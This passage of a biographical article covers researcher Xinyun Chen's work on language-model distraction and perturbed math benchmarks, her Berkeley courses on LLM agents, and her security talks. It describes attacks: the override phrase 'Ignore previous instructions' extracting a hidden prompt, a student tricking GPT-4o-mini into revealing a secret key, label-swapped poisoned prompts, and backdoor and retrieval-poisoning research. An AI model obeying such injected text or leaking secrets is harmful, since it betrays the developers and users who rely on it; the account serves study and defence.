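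Later work found similar limits. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tested Llama 2 and Gemini Pro and focused on the weaknesses of small models as optimisers. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) credits OPRO with establishing this way of using language models, but reports that it depends heavily on the model and does poorly on continuous numerical problems. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) attributes such failures to misunderstanding the structure of a problem and making mistakes while carrying out the solution.

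### Distracting sentences and altered problems

Chen had studied small changes to images that made networks fail, and at Google she worked on a similar weakness in language models. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi, Chen and six colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems. The paper appeared at ICML, another of the main machine learning conferences, and Chen, the second author, has equal credit with Shi, the first.

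In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age 20 years ago, which doesn't affect the answer.

Codex, writing out its reasoning, solved 95% of 100 original problems but only 72.4% of 4,000 versions with an extra sentence added. It solved all of the roughly 40 altered versions for just 6% of the problems. It scored 63.1% when the extra sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was not, so the added length alone does not explain the errors.

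Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its score on the altered problems to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. Two years later, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models were still significantly sensitive to irrelevant information, and that training on problems with strong distractions helped.

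*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), on which Chen is the sixteenth of 18 authors, makes small changes to 279 of the hardest MATH problems, and these changes do affect the answer. Each problem has two variants. The method that solves the original also solves the simple variant, but the hard variant requires a different one.

For example, in the original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that those three were sitting in a row. The answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give talks in order, and the first and third speakers must each have been sitting next to the second. The answer is 1/36, because the second speaker must have been in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

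All 18 models did worse on the hard variants than on the originals. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones. The paper attributes part of the drop to models applying memorised methods without checking that they still fitted, but the hard variants are also more difficult in themselves. After a manual inspection of 20 errors, it attributes about 40% of o1-mini's and about 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, so most of the errors in that small sample had other causes. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

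### Gemini

Chen worked on reasoning and deep research for Gemini, but only a general description of that work is public, and her biographies do not describe what she contributed to any particular version. Some of her papers include experiments with Gemini models, but that is not evidence that Google built the papers' methods into Gemini.

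## Teaching at Berkeley and public statements about AI

Chen, who had been a student instructor at Berkeley, later taught her two courses on LLM agents there with Song. Berkeley students could take them for credit, and anyone else could follow them online.

### Two courses on LLM agents

Song taught Large Language Model Agents (CS294/194-196) from September to December 2024, with Chen as co-instructor. Chen almost certainly helped design the course too. According to a notice from ACTION, a research institute that Song helps lead, Song developed the online course with a research scientist at Google DeepMind, whom the notice does not name.

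Guest speakers gave nearly all of the two-hour Monday lectures. The syllabus on the course page, *Large Language Model Agents* (2024), has 12 sessions, on subjects from software development and office work to robotics. Chen did not give a lecture, but Zhou and Tian, who had hosted her internships, each gave one. The reading for Zhou's lecture included two of Chen's papers, one on self-correction and one on how the order of a problem's premises affects a model's reasoning.

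Two of the 12 sessions were mainly about safety. Ben Mann of Anthropic spoke about measuring what agents can do and about his company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Song gave the last lecture, on safe and trustworthy agents and AI policy.

Safety featured more in the practical work. To earn a certificate, online students had to complete 12 short quizzes and write an article of about 500 words, and some certificates also required three lab assignments. Two of the labs were about attacking and defending language models, according to *LLM Agents MOOC*, one student's account of the course. The student got GPT-4o-mini to reveal a secret key by telling it an absurd story about Bilbo Baggins as a tech intern, and found attacking easier than defending. The course also had a hackathon with $100,000 in prizes, and Startup Networks' *LLM Agents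 MOOC Hackathon* lists safety as one of the hackathon's five tracks.

Advanced Large Language Model Agents (CS294/194-280) followed in spring 2025 and focused more on reasoning, code and mathematics. Chen gave the opening lecture. Three of the other 11 lectures were about mathematical proof, including one on AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing proofs that a computer can check. Charles Sutton, another of Chen's former mentors, spoke about coding agents and about using AI to find security flaws in software.

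Only Song's closing lecture was wholly about the safety and security of agents. One student's summary, *Berkeley Rdi Agents Mooc Overview*, includes her examples of agent software that was open to SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody hides database commands in ordinary input. As a remedy, it lists several layers of defence, such as cleaning the input, making the model harder to fool and monitoring the system while it runs. Students could also enter the AgentX competition, whose research track included AI safety and alignment, according to Berkeley RDI's *AgentX Workshop*.

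Song co-directs Berkeley RDI, the Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence, which hosts the courses. The center has published enrolment figures only for the whole series. Its *Agentic AI Summit 2025 Livestream* (2025) lists over 25,000 registered learners, and its *Agentic AI Summit* (2026) lists more than 40,000. The later figure includes people who joined after Chen's two courses, and neither figure shows how many finished.

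Spring 2025 is the last edition that Chen is known to have taught. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2025) announced a new course starting that September but did not name its instructors. Chen was not among the course's speakers, but this does not rule her out as an instructor, because she was co-instructor in fall 2024 without giving a lecture.

### Her lecture on inference-time techniques

Chen gave her lecture, "Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning", on 27 January 2025. Two people who followed the course published notes on the lecture, *Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning* and *Inference Time Techniques* (2025), which agree on the main points.

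She began with the rapid progress of reasoning models since September 2024. She explained that these models all wrote a long chain of thought before answering. Developers can train a model to do this, but users can also get some of the benefit from an existing model by letting it generate more text. Most of the lecture covered three ways to use that extra text.

One approach is to have the model work longer on a single answer. The instruction "Let's think step by step" helps, but not as much as showing the model several worked examples, which somebody has to write. Chen had co-written a paper on analogical prompting, which removes the need for handwritten examples. The model recalls similar problems and solves them before solving the real one. For a programming problem, it can also start by writing a short tutorial on the algorithms it will need. Analogical prompting did better than both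 the simple instruction and the handwritten examples.

Another way is to generate many answers and choose among them. Self-consistency does this by counting final answers. Programs are harder to compare, because two that do the same job can look quite different. Chen used AlphaCode to show how to compare what programs do instead:

1. Discard the programs that fail the sample tests in the problem.
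2. Have a second model, trained for the purpose, write new test inputs.
3. Run the remaining programs on those inputs, and group together the ones that give the same outputs.
4. Pick one program from each of the ten largest groups.

This improved on discarding failed programs alone, though it still fell short of a perfect choice.

Summaries and other free text have no final answer to count and no outputs to compare. For these, Chen described universal self-consistency, another method from her research, in which the model reads all its answers and picks the one most consistent with the rest. The idea is that a model may be bad at judging whether an answer is right but better at identifying which answers agree. The method depends on how well the model handles long inputs, since it has to read every answer at once. It can also select a wrong answer if the model makes the same mistake most of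 the time.

A separately trained model can evaluate the answers instead, and a strong one works better than picking the most common answer. Models that check every step benefit more from additional samples than models that check only the final result. However, a model trained to evaluate one kind of task may not work on another.

The third way is to have the model revise its answer. On this, Chen presented self-debugging, along with her finding that models often made their reasoning worse when they revised it without reliable feedback.

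She then considered how to divide a fixed amount of computation between new attempts and revisions. Repeatedly revising one answer worked better on easy problems, and a mixture worked best on harder ones, though the right balance also depended on the model.

Chen ended the lecture with quotations from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that general methods that keep improving with more computation have great power, and that researchers should not build their own discoveries into AI systems. Nearly everything in the lecture relied on a general model doing more work rather than on an added symbolic module, though quoting Sutton doesn't prove that Chen had given up her 2021 view that scale alone was not enough.

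Neither set of notes mentions safety. The lecture was about getting better answers, and Song covered security at the end of the course.

### Workshops on security and agents

dblp's *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)* lists Chen as a co-editor of the AISec proceedings during her three years as co-chair of the workshop, which is held alongside one of the main computer security conferences.

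The programme for the 2024 workshop, AISec's *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024), shows that the field was still working on problems from her doctoral years. Four of the 18 accepted papers were about backdoors, and another was about making adversarial examples transfer better between models. One keynote speaker, Alina Oprea, discussed a newer problem, the poisoning of documents that a language model looks up to answer a question. The call for papers also invited work on the misuse of AI, including automated hacking and misinformation, and on the safety and ethics of generative AI.

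In 2021, while still a student, Chen co-organised five workshops on robustness, security or social responsibility at different conferences, as well as a tutorial on attacks in computer vision. By 2024, the workshop she helped run at CVPR had shifted its focus to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many AI products depend on.

Chen, Song and six others organised ICLR's *Workshop on Large Language Models for Agents*, which took place a few months before the first Berkeley course. The workshop's description lists risks as one of its four subjects, along with methods, tasks and theories.

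### The 2023 talk on attacks and language models

Chen gave the fullest public account of her views on language model security in *Adversarial Learning Meets Large Language Models*, an April 2023 talk at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. She started with the models' recent successes and then turned to their failures. Chatbots confidently stated falsehoods, including Microsoft's new Bing, even though it could search the web. They were also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in a model's input overrides the developer's instructions. In her example, somebody wrote "Ignore previous instructions" and the model revealed its hidden prompt.

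Chen spent much of the talk connecting such failures with older research, including her own. She suggested thinking of an adversarial example as a distraction. A slight change to the pixels distracts an image classifier from what is in the picture, much as an irrelevant sentence distracts a language model from a math problem. She thought distraction mattered in practice because a model that reads search results has to find the relevant parts among a lot of other text.

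Researchers often make image classifiers more robust by adding altered images to their training data. Chen and her colleagues applied the same idea to a language model without retraining it, by putting worked examples with irrelevant sentences into the prompt. The model then did much better on problems containing such sentences, but none of the prompts they tried made it reliable. When it gave one answer per problem, it solved every altered version of fewer than 27% of the problems.

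The comparison is loose, because an attacker alters an image specifically to cause an error, whereas these sentences were ordinary text that nobody had tuned against the model. A determined attacker could probably cause more errors.

In the second half, Chen moved from poisoned training data to poisoned prompts. Suppose a prompt contains example film reviews in which the favourable ones are labelled "negative" and the hostile ones "positive". A model could rely on the word meanings it learned in training, or it could follow the swapped labels. Larger models were more likely to follow the labels. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what its users ask, made models less likely to follow them.

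Whether this is a weakness is debatable. Someone who wants a model to use unusual labels would want it to follow the examples. But following them becomes a security problem when an attacker can write part of the prompt, which is more likely for an agent that reads web pages or email.

Chen concluded that language models share some vulnerabilities with earlier systems and also have new ones. She considered instruction tuning promising but said that models also needed to become more robust to prompt injection. All the dangers she described in the talk came from bad inputs, bad data or error. She did not discuss whether a model might pursue aims of its own.

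### What she has said about AI in general

When Meta Research profiled Chen as one of the company's fellows in July 2021, she said her research aimed to make programming accessible to ordinary users and to make machine learning models more secure and trustworthy. Security was one of her stated goals well before she worked on large language models.

In the same profile she said, with a laugh, "I am not creating AI that will take people's jobs". She added, "Machines still have a long way to go. They are still very basic".

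Her comment about jobs was more a description of what she was trying to do than a forecast. She made it lightly, in a profile by a company that was funding her as a student, so it would be unfair to treat it as her considered view of AI and employment. Nothing public shows whether she would say the same today.

Her description of machines as "very basic" was reasonable in 2021, but AlphaCode showed the next year that it was out of date, at least for programming. By January 2025 Chen was telling her Berkeley students about the rapid progress of reasoning models, which had been most impressive in competition mathematics and coding.

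The fall 2024 course description is more confident. It calls LLM agents the "upcoming breakthrough in AI" and predicts that they will transform daily life, though it also lists their limitations and risks as topics. Chen co-taught the course and may have written some of this, but course descriptions are partly advertisements, and it would be a mistake to attribute the wording to her alone.

A limited search found no interview, talk or post in which Chen gives a view on AI alignment, catastrophic risk, regulation or a pause in AI development, though she may have discussed them somewhere the search missed. She helped run a course that included lectures by Song on AI policy and Mann on Anthropic's safety policy, but these are not evidence of her own views. Her 2026 biography lists AI safety among the subjects she works on at Meta without specifying which problems, which could range from prompt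 injection to the control of much more capable systems.
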